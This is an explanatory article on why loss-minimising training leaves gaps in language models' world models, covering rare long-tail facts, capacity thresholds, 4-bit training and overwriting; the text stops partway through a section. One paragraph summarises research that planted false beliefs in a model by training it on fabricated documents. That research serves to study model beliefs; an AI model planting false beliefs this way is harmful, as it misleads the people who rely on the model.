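# Gaps in the world models that loss minimisation builds: rare facts, unseen situations and the model itself

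## How a model comes to know things by reducing a loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its builders choose a formula that scores its outputs against a body of training data, and training adjusts the parameters to make that score, the *loss*, as small as possible. The parameters start out random, but by the end of training the network can have learned a great deal about the world, such as the name of France's capital. All the pressure to learn comes from the loss, which measures performance only on the training data. There is therefore little pressure to learn a fact that seldom affects the loss, and none to learn how to handle a situation that the data never contains.

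Most of what researchers know about the resulting gaps comes from studying large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their basic training task is to predict the next piece of text.

### Surprise, measured in bits

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary model that has a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

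The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits and works as a measure of surprise. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits. If it is "that", the loss is about 3.6 bits. The loss is zero when the model gives the right word all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training averages the loss over every position in a batch of text.

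Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. For each parameter, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss on the current examples, and how steeply the loss would fall. Together, these values make up the *gradient*. (Strictly, the gradient points uphill and training steps the opposite way, but people in this field often use the word loosely for the downhill direction.) Training moves every parameter a little way downhill, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, sums this up as guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The real text has "had", so the update makes "had" more probable after "Mary", and the cycle repeats with "Mary had". Nobody has to label the text,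 because the correct answer is always the word that comes next.

After each prediction, training compares the model's guess with what a person wrote, then discards the guess and continues from the real text. It never tests what would have happened if someone had acted on the guess.

This first, long stage is called *pre-training*, and it uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Dolma, an open English collection, contains three trillion tokens. The shorter stages that follow are together called *post-training*. Developers first train the model on sample instructions paired with good responses, using the same kind of loss. They then use people's choices between pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. Post-training turns a predictor of web pages into an assistant, but Jurafsky and Martin attribute the knowledge such models display to pre-training.

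### Why predicting text takes facts

A model can predict a lot of text from grammar and common phrases, but not all of it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Grammar roughly narrows the next word to a name, but only a model with the fact stored in its parameters can put most of its probability on "Virginia". Across billions of such sentences, a network that has stored the facts will have a lower loss than one that hasn't, and the gradient steps lead towards the network with the facts.

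Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues observed this under controlled conditions in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They chose the attributes at random, so that none gave a clue to any other. They then calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it had learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the population but had stored nothing about any individual, which they call the "no knowledge" baseline. A model can only get below this baseline by storing something about particular people. Memorising sentences would not be enough, because the team tested each person with sentence patterns that training had not used for that person.

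The models went through three phases. They first learned the population statistics, very quickly, which brought the loss down to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It finally dropped below the baseline as the models began to connect names with attributes. Next-token prediction alone therefore gets facts into the parameters, but only after the general patterns.

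The loss is calculated only from the training text and the model's probabilities, so truth is not its target. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a network flexible enough to represent any function would minimise the pre-training loss by giving each token a probability equal to the share of cases in which it follows the preceding string in the training data. This ideal predictor would be right where the text is right, but if most writers repeated a mistake, it would repeat the mistake at the same rate. Jurafsky and Martin give the milder example of "The professor said that he". A model trained on enough sentences like this may come to associate professors with men, by the same mechanism that leads it to associate Virginia Woolf with her essay.

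### World models and beliefs

Researchers often call what a network has stored a *world model*, but they disagree on what the phrase means. The survey *World Models* (2026) found the term applied to planning systems that predict the results of actions, video generators that do not model actions, and language models.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a strict definition of a world model and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, and the output is a set of commands to the motors. The network contains a world model and uses it if, somewhere between input and output, a simple function can convert the network's internal numbers into the robot's position on a floor plan, and this position is enough to determine how the robot moves. The function has to be simple because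 a complicated enough one could extract a floor plan from almost anything. Good performance is also not enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

For a discussion of gaps, we can define a world model more loosely as whatever inside a trained system carries information about the world and lets the system predict it. It need not be a single coherent map, and it can be detailed about French cities but contain almost nothing about the villages around them.

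*Belief* is a more contested word. Here it means what a model reliably treats as true across different ways of asking, with no claim about consciousness. Whether language models have anything that fits even this modest description is an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision, others for a bet at stated odds. Then they tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models this worked well. A number inferred from one group of answers put the remaining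 answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, so for them "belief" is a shakier description. (All three settings involve yes-or-no unknowns, which is a narrow slice of what people ask models about.)

Consistency may not be enough to make something inside a model a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for calling it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Beliefs can also be shallow. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave a model false beliefs by training it further on tens of thousands of fabricated documents, then checked whether the falsehoods affected its answers in tasks that didn't mention them. To test for a belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, they asked for a smart oven's code or an estimate of a bakery's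 maintenance budget. The planted beliefs mostly carried over to such tasks, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In one odd case, it is hard to say what the model believed. After training on a false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that relied on it.

### Three ways to get a fact wrong

A model can answer a question wrongly because it has no belief about the answer, has a false one, or fails to retrieve a true one. These causes can't be told apart from its answer to a single question.

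*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a leading open model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had no stored date, and so no belief about his birthday, and was producing plausible answers. If it had held a false belief, like the planted one about the oven temperature, it would have given the same wrong date each time, however the question was worded, and used that date to calculate his age.

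*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates failed retrieval with the rock band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail to retrieve the same fact when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The paper therefore distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the original training text, such as the source passage cut off just before the answer. Producing the fact without such cues is *recall*. The model *knows* the fact only if it answers each of four test questions correctly in most attempts, including two questions that run in the reverse direction.

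The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are very different. A missing fact calls for more data or a larger model. When a model has encoded a fact but cannot recall it, Calderon and colleagues suggest post-training and letting the model reason before it answers.

### The long tail

The pressure on a model to learn a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in the training data. Each appearance is one *exposure*. Nobody can count exposures exactly, because one fact can be worded in endless ways, so researchers count something close. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) do this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. When they read one document matched this way for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents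 contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. *LMEnt* (2025) does the same with smaller chunks of text. Such counts are good for telling a fact with ten mentions from one with ten thousand, but much less good for telling three mentions from five.

The counts are very unequal. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common word appears about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. Suppose a collection of text mentions a million different people on that pattern, and mentions the most famous of them a million times. The second most famous gets 500,000 mentions, the thousandth 1,000, the hundred-thousandth ten, and the last just one. The thousand most famous people then account for a little over half of all mentions. The other 999,000, known as the *long tail*, make up the remaining 48%, though hardly any of them adds much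 individually.

Facts in web text follow a similar curve, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey that also sorts the tail by language, culture, specialism and date. Collecting more text does not remove the tail, because new text mentions new people as well as those already in the collection. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a constant share of items in distributions of this kind often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

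Rarity does not hurt all facts equally, though. Kalai and Vempala distinguish *arbitrary* facts, which no rule determines, from *systematic* ones, which follow from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. What a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. If the training data never mentions it, nothing else in the data will reveal it. That 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, and a model that has learned to compare numbers will get it right whether or not that pair has ever appeared in print. For a systematic fact, what counts is how often the data exercises the rule. Arbitrary facts have to go in one at a time. (Plenty of facts fall somewhere between: a surname is some evidence about a birthplace, just not very good evidence.)

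An input is *on-distribution* if the training data contains plenty like it, such as a question about where a famous poet was born. It is *off-distribution* if it lies beyond the tail, where the data contains little or nothing like it. Kalai and Vempala's example is a prompt that asks for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, who do not exist. News from after the training data ends can also be off-distribution if it describes a situation unlike any before it.

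The frequency-matching ideal from *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* is undefined for a string of text that never occurs in the training data, because the share of cases in which each token follows it is zero divided by zero. A real network still outputs probabilities for that string, as it does for any input. These come from what it learned from other text, and they may be very good (as with the two numbers) or bad.

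Training penalises a false belief only when the training data calls for a prediction that depends on it. This limits a common claim about AI training, familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "reality hits back" argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, that training corrects false beliefs because it penalises the wrong predictions they lead to. The claim leaves open what happens to a belief that the data tests once in three trillion tokens, or never.

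## How much a fact is worth to the loss, and what the average hides

The training loss is an average over every token in the data, so a little arithmetic shows how much any one fact can contribute to it. Sort the tokens into groups according to the piece of knowledge that helps to predict them. The average then becomes a sum:

loss = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

In each term, f is the share of all tokens that fall into the group, and s is the model's average surprise at them, in bits. Suppose the model learns fact number *i*, which lowers its surprise at that group's tokens from bᵢ to aᵢ. The loss falls by

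fᵢ × (bᵢ − aᵢ)

Surprise can't go below zero, so learning a fact lowers the loss by at most fᵢ × bᵢ, the fact's frequency times the surprise before it was learned. If the frequency is zero, learning the fact doesn't lower the loss, however large the surprise would have been.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a sum of this kind in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities often appear abruptly. They proposed that knowledge comes in small pieces, which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most-used pieces first. To test this, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles that appeared in the data at very unequal frequencies. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in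 order of frequency. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

In real language models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which suggests that several pieces of knowledge help to predict each token. Tokens in ordinary text therefore don't fall cleanly into groups, but the calculation still shows roughly how much a single fact affects the loss.

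### What three pieces of knowledge are worth

The table compares three illustrative cases. A grammatical regularity helps with 1 token in 100 and saves a tenth of a bit each time. A well-known fact matters for 1 token in a million and an obscure one for 1 token in 100 billion. Each fact saves 10 bits when it matters, which means raising the probability of the right word from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The last column multiplies the average saving per token by three trillion tokens, the size of the Dolma collection.

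| What the model learns | Share of tokens | Bits saved each time | Bits saved per token of text | Bits saved over 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical regularity | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 billion |
| Well-known fact | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.00001 | 30 million |
| Obscure fact | 1 in 100 billion | 10 | 0.0000000001 | 300 |
| Fact that never appears | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the obscure fact lowers the loss a hundred times as much as learning the regularity each time it applies, but the regularity applies so much more often that it lowers the overall loss ten million times as much. Learning the obscure fact changes the tenth decimal place of the overall loss.

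A tail of a billion facts as obscure as this one would affect 1 token in 100 and save 0.1 bits per token, a hundred times what the regularity saves. But a model has to learn each of those facts separately, whereas it needs to learn the regularity only once.

It also follows from the formula that learning a fact lowers the loss less if the model can already partly guess it. If a surname narrows a birthplace down to eight equally likely towns, only 3 bits of surprise are left to remove. Badhe and colleagues point out that a model can often get a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true but improbable name.

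A fact's importance also has no effect on the loss. If 30 web pages mention a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and 30 others mention a minor footballer's place of birth, the two facts count equally, provided they are equally hard to guess. Developers who want a model to learn the drug interaction more reliably have to repeat it in the data or change the loss.

### Packing a knapsack

If storage were unlimited, a model could store everything that reduced its loss, even in the tenth decimal place. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so storing one thing leaves less room for others. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare the problem with packing a knapsack, where a good way to choose items is in order of value per unit of space. Here the value is a reduction in loss and the space is bits of storage.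 They call the reduction in loss from one more bit of storage its *marginal value*.

For arbitrary facts, the marginal value turns out to be very simple. Suppose that a person's birthplace is one of 1,024 equally likely towns. A model that doesn't know the answer faces 10 bits of surprise, and recording which town it is also takes 10 bits. If there were only two possible towns, both figures would be 1 bit. The amount of surprise cancels out, so each stored bit saves p bits of loss, where p is the frequency of the fact. Gu and colleagues prove that if all the facts in a collection have the same frequency p, the lowest loss that a model with M bits of storage can reach is

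F(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where H is the number of bits needed to store all the facts and C is the loss that remains after storing them. Plotted against storage, this is a straight line sloping down until everything fits, and flat after that.

Each bit used to store the obscure fact in the table lowers the loss by one hundred-billionth of a bit per token. The grammatical regularity probably takes more bits to store, but even if it took a million, each one would lower the loss by a hundred times as much as a bit used for the fact.

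On general web text, each extra bit of storage reduces the loss by less than the one before, because the first bits go on patterns that turn up everywhere and later bits go on rarer ones. Gu and colleagues assume, in line with many measurements, that the loss on web text falls with storage M as C + A × M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Now suppose we mix a collection of biographies into the web text, so that each biographical fact matters for 1 token in 10 million. Each bit of capacity used on biographies then lowers the loss by one ten-millionth of a bit per token. As long as another bit used on web text would lower it by more, say two ten-millionths, the model that minimises the loss stores no biographies. They all become worth storing when the benefit from web text falls to one ten-millionth, because their facts all have the same frequency.

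Gu and colleagues prove that an ideal learner behaves this way. Below a certain capacity, it does no better than guessing on the biographies, even though it may have ample room to store them all. Once its capacity is far enough above that threshold, it learns every one. The researchers call this jump a *phase transition*, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as freezing.

Setting the two marginal values equal gives the frequency that a fact needs in order to be worth storing:

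threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The threshold falls a little faster than model size rises, so a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts somewhat more than ten times as rare.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, reach nearly the same problem through data compression theory. They also minimise a frequency-weighted sum of losses under a storage limit, but they let the frequencies vary as they do in real text. The optimal model then stores facts from the most common down to a cut-off, and extra capacity moves that cut-off towards rarer facts.

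To check this, they trained models of different sizes on biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and split the loss on the facts into four classes by frequency. The smallest models improved only on the most frequent class, and the rarer classes began to improve only at larger sizes. When every person appeared equally often, the loss hardly moved until the models reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply. The sudden change in Gu and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the facts having equal frequencies. In natural text, different facts are learned at different model sizes, so the average loss falls gradually.

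### The threshold in trained models

Gu and colleagues tested their argument using biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and varied the *mixing ratio*, the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if the model completed the sentence exactly.

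A model of 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, had an accuracy of 0.4% when the biographies' share of the training tokens was 0.2, and 0.8% when it was 0.25. Accuracy then rose to 7% at a share of 0.3, 28% at 0.35 and 58% at 0.45. For a model of 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. When Gu and colleagues kept the share fixed and increased the size of the model, accuracy again stayed near zero and then climbed quickly past 60%.

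To test whether the models with low ratios just needed more training, Gu and colleagues continued the runs with a ratio of 0.2, training the smaller model for 16 times as long and the larger one for four times as long. By the end, the smaller model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still scored close to zero. The 70-million-parameter model that reached 58% had trained on each biography only about 450 times. For small models with this much competition from other data, the share of the data that a fact takes up matters more than the number of times it appears. The models in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment had no such competition, because they trained only on biographies.

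The threshold also explains why removing facts from the training data can help. If some people are removed and the mixing ratio stays fixed, each remaining person appears more often. In one set of runs, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of them, accuracy rose to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but nearly zero when they kept 62.5%, because each person was again too rare.

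Shortening the facts works for the same reason, because more of them fit into the same number of tokens. The team tested this on real Wikipedia biographies by adding condensed entries that contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

The threshold also applies to facts that follow from a rule, so a model can miss them if its training data uses the rule too rarely. Gu and colleagues removed every document containing the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical web pages and added worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models failed to learn the method when these examples made up too small a share of the training mixture, but learned it quickly above a certain share.

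To measure how the threshold changes with model size, the team sorted 10,000 invented people into 100 groups with different frequencies and noted the first group on which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold frequency fell in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.28, using a value of α that the team measured separately on web text. At the observed rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

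They found a similar trend in three families of published models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using the number of views of a Wikipedia page to estimate how often the training data mentions its subject. This is weaker evidence, since page views give only a rough estimate and the slope of the trend differed between families.

Most of these runs used models far smaller than any that people now use as assistants. Gu and colleagues saw the same jump at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but with at most 20,000 biographies and very short training. They also lacked the resources to repeat most runs with different random starting points. Their theory describes the best possible use of storage and leaves out training, including the interference between tasks that *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to learning rare ones.

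If the threshold does move with size as they predict, larger models have smaller gaps. It also means that experiments on small models can mislead developers. A common way to choose training data is to try out the candidates on a small model first. A small model may gain nothing from a collection of facts that a large one would learn almost completely, so the test would reject useful data. The sources at stake are often a tiny part of the whole: in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family, Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens. (Many of Wikipedia's facts appear elsewhere on the web as well, so their true frequency is higher.)

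### Similar losses, different knowledge

The frequency weighting also limits what developers can learn from a loss curve. They usually judge a training run by its *validation loss*, the average loss on text held back from training, or by its *perplexity*, the exponential of that average. (A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.) As *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) notes, frequent tokens and local grammar dominate this average, so it may barely change when the facts a model has stored change.

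Much of the average loss also comes from tokens that are hard to predict even with the relevant facts. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. Losses close to zero were the most common, but they added little to the average, which came mainly from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. Some of these tokens presumably depend on facts the model lacks, but others reflect free choices of wording that no amount of knowledge would predict, so a missing fact is hard to notice among them.

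Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how far a model's loss and its knowledge can diverge. They tested a method that makes training cheaper by rounding numbers. Networks spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each. Newer chips can multiply 4-bit numbers much faster, though 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. Developers have mostly judged the results by loss and benchmark scores, and by those measures the results are good. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, with a validation loss that stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout.

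Lu and Zhang trained pairs of much smaller networks, one with 16-bit multiplication and one with 4-bit, on the same data in the same order. The data contained biographies of invented people, divided evenly into nine groups. People in the first group appeared once, those in the second twice, and so on, doubling up to 256. After training, Lu and Zhang tested recall in each group and plotted it against the number of appearances. They used the horizontal gap between the two curves to measure how many times more appearances the 4-bit network needed to reach the same recall as the 16-bit network.

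When the data consisted only of biographies, the 4-bit network needed 1.32 times as many exposures, although its validation loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies made up 7% of a billion tokens of web text, it needed 1.52 times as many, and its validation loss was 2% higher. Each ratio is an average over six pairs of runs, and the 95% intervals (1.16 to 1.50 and 1.35 to 1.71) are well above 1. On web text the comparison covers only facts that appeared between about 10 and 100 times, because both networks rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

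Part of the gap comes from rounding during the test. When Lu and Zhang tested the 4-bit networks with 16-bit multiplication, the figures fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

They also compared each 4-bit network with its 16-bit partner at an earlier point in training, when the partner's loss equalled the 4-bit network's final loss. The 4-bit networks still needed about 1.2 times as many exposures. This result is less secure than the others. On web text, without the rounding at test time, the ratio fell to 1.11, and its interval included 1, which would mean no difference.

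### Why the average barely moved

Lu and Zhang explain the small differences in loss with a short formula (Proposition 3). If we take one person from each of the nine groups, they have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 biographies between them. The most frequent person has 256 of these, or about half. The top two have three quarters, and the five least frequent have 6% between them. When validation text is drawn in the same proportions, these shares are also each person's weight in the average loss.

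Now suppose that 4-bit training makes every exposure count for less, so that a network needs 1.32 times as many. For a person with 256 biographies, the effect is the same as having 194 of them. Both networks know that person thoroughly, so the loss hardly changes. For a person with four biographies the effect is like having three, at a stage when each one still makes a big difference. If facts with 2^x appearances have loss L(x) under 16-bit training and L(x − δ) under 4-bit training, the average loss rises by

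ΔL = Σ q(x) 2^x [L(x − δ) − L(x)] / Σ q(x) 2^x

Here q(x) is the share of facts with 2^x appearances, and δ is the delay in doublings, about 0.4 for a factor of 1.32. The factor 2^x gives most of the weight to frequent facts, for which the difference in brackets is close to zero.

The measurements fit this explanation. In the runs on biographies alone, the 4-bit networks' loss was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher for facts that appeared one to four times, and at most 0.07 nats higher for those that appeared 32 times or more. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The average difference was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency, as they are in validation loss. The stock phrases that all the biographies share diluted it further, leaving the 0.5% difference that a developer would see.

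On web text, the loss missed the problem partly because the validation text contained none of the biographies. This is close to normal practice, since a few held-back documents will contain very few of the rare facts in trillions of training tokens. The choice of validation text can greatly affect even ordinary design decisions, such as how large a model should be for a given computing budget. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) finds that changing the validation text moved the best number of parameters by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest.

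Lu and Zhang traced some of the extra exposures to noise in the gradient. When they used 4-bit numbers only for calculating the gradient, the loss rose by just 0.1%, but the network needed 13% more exposures. Adding random noise of the same size to a 16-bit network's gradient had almost the same effect. Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes, divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so noise makes every step smaller. Noise also replaces some of the useful information in the step that remains. When they doubled the noise in tests, this second effect accounted for about two thirds of the extra exposures and persisted to the end of training.

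Methods for repairing 4-bit training also improve the loss more than they improve recall. Lu and Zhang adapted NVIDIA's recipe to their networks and found that it removed 60% of the difference in loss but only 42% of the extra exposures needed to learn a fact. A team that tuned its recipe by the loss would therefore stop too early. On web text the recipe removed perhaps an eighth of the extra exposures, though that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of runs.

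Lu and Zhang's result shows that a close match in loss is not enough to rule out missing rare facts, but it does not show that NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model is missing any. Their largest network had fewer than 100 million parameters, no run used more than a billion tokens, and they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on an ordinary graphics card. They leave open whether the effect grows or shrinks at full scale.

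More extreme rounding gives a larger effect, though the result needs careful interpretation. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters whose weights could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, the three-valued model had 1.6 times the perplexity of a 16-bit model, but its measured stored knowledge was one-eleventh as large. At 50 million, it stored only 6% as much knowledge as the 16-bit model.

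Frequency can't be the cause here, because every person appeared equally often in the data. The larger models stored many facts, then appeared to lose most of them late in training because of an instability in the layer that produces the output probabilities. In the collapsed 25-million-parameter models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined token by token, all the extra loss came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. Birth cities, universities and majors were still stored intact. The measure of knowledge adds up the loss on all of a person's attributes, so very bad predictions of the month lowered the total enough to hide the facts the models still stored. The experiment is good evidence that an average can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the models had forgotten nearly everything.

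### When the loss falls and recall falls with it

In Lu and Zhang's experiments, the network with the higher loss knew less, but during a single training run, either loss or knowledge can improve while the other gets worse. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied *continual pre-training*, in which developers train a finished model further on new text, typically to update its knowledge. They chose 100 people and places and collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them, all newer than the versions in Dolma. After each pass through the pages, they asked the model ten questions about each person or place and scored its answers by how many words of the correct answer they contained.

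The clearest result came from a Llama model with a billion parameters, trained for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages. Perplexity fell quickly and then levelled off. Recall on questions about those pages rose from about 30% to a peak of 37 or 38% between the third and fifth passes, then dropped below its starting level, to between 20 and 23%, and stayed there.

The pattern was less consistent in the shorter runs of ten passes on the full set of pages. With the standard training method, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's perplexity improved from 8.28 after two passes to 7.65 after ten, while its recall dropped from 45% to 35%, below its starting point of 41%. But the small Llama model's recall reached 40% by the fourth pass and stayed there, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with almost the same recall as it started with.

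The pages contained the information the model needed. When Mousavi and colleagues let the original small Llama model consult the right page while answering, it scored around 60%. They attribute the decline to overwriting. The parts of the network involved in recalling a fact changed from one pass to the next, so training kept replacing connections that had just begun to work. The loss could keep falling meanwhile because it covers every word on the page, and a model can always lower it by fitting the exact wording more closely.

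Some of the drop may have another explanation. The models were assistants, and the extra training used plain text with no questions or instructions in it. In the 100-pass run, the small Llama model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes, which is about chance level. The model may have been losing the ability to answer questions as well as, or instead of, the facts. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the facts could still have been encoded when recall failed.

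The study also provides little evidence about the long tail, because even its "low-frequency" people, who include Ed Sheeran and Theresa May, had to appear in at least 1,000 documents. The models still learned less about this group, and what they learned tended not to last.

Mousavi and colleagues recommend testing the facts directly to decide when to stop training, because the version of a model with the lowest loss rarely had the best recall. That advice holds whether the small Llama model lost the facts or the ability to produce them, since neither problem was visible in its perplexity.

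## Why rare examples are overwritten before they add up

Mousavi and colleagues blamed overwriting for the facts their models lost during extra training. Overwriting can also stop a network from learning something rare in the first place. Each example of it moves the parameters a little in a useful direction, but if later training steps move them back before the next example, the network has to start again. The knapsack account of capacity leaves out this process.

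*Why Larger Models Learn More* studies the process in detail. It starts from the known pattern that more data lowers a small model's loss only towards a floor, which a larger model can get below. The larger model must therefore predict some part of the data better than the small one could even with unlimited training. To find out which part, and why, the paper first examines a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

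### Which features a network keeps

The problem is a mixture of 32 tasks. Each example consists of 1,024 random numbers and a label that identifies the task, and the network has to predict a target calculated from certain weighted sums of the numbers, called *features*. No two tasks share a feature, so learning one task never helps with another. In most of the experiments, the frequency of the *k*th most common task is proportional to 1/k², so the most common task supplies 62% of the examples and the rarest 0.06%.

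The network's shared encoder reduces the 1,024 numbers to N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task turns these into a prediction. N is the encoder's *width*. It works like a number of slots, each with room for one feature, that all the tasks have to share.

Let π be a task's share of the examples, and λ the strength of one of its features, meaning how much squared error the network makes on that task for lack of the feature. The feature's *utility* is the product of the two:

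utility = π × λ

The team proves that the encoder with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of all the other features. (A slot can also hold a blend of features, but no blend gives a lower loss.)

For example, suppose there are two tasks and three slots. The common task supplies 80% of the examples and the rare one 20%, and each task has three features, with strengths of 10, 5 and 3.

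| Feature | Share of examples (π) | Strength (λ) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Common task, second | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Common task, third | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Rare task, first | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Rare task, second | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rare task, third | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The common task has the three highest utilities, so it gets all three slots. The remaining loss is 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6, and the network is as bad at the rare task as if it had never trained on it. Giving the third slot to the rare task's first feature would cut the error on that task from 18 to 8, but it would raise the overall loss to 4.0, so training leads away from this solution.

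A fourth slot would go to the rare task's first feature, so the *critical width* for that feature is four. The model could also learn it with only three slots if the rare task's share of the examples rose to 25%. The feature would then have a utility of 2.5 and take the third slot from the common task's third feature, which would have a utility of 2.25. The same would happen if the common task were instead simpler, with a third feature of strength 1. A rare task does worst if it is also complex, with its strength divided among many weak features.

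To test the theorem, the team gave every task a single feature of the same strength, so that utility depended only on frequency. The *k*th most common task should then need a width of *k*. Results from networks of 17 widths matched this almost perfectly, with small differences due to the gaps between the widths tested. In the version with several features per task, the team also trained some networks for a million steps, ten times as long as usual. These networks still did little better than guessing the average on tasks beyond their capacity.

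### When the pull of common tasks fades

The theorem describes the best solution but not how training gets there. At each step, the gradient combines the changes that would help with each example in the batch, and most of those examples come from common tasks. The team derives a limit on how strong the common tasks' part of the gradient can be:

size of common-task gradient ≤ 2 × √(u × δ)

Here u is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the *residual*, the loss due to common features that the network hasn't learned yet. In the small case, u is 8. Before any learning, δ is 8 + 4 + 2.4 = 14.4, and the limit is about 21.5. Once the network has learned the first two features, δ is 2.4 and the limit is about 8.8. When it has learned all three, the limit is zero, so the common task no longer changes the parameters.

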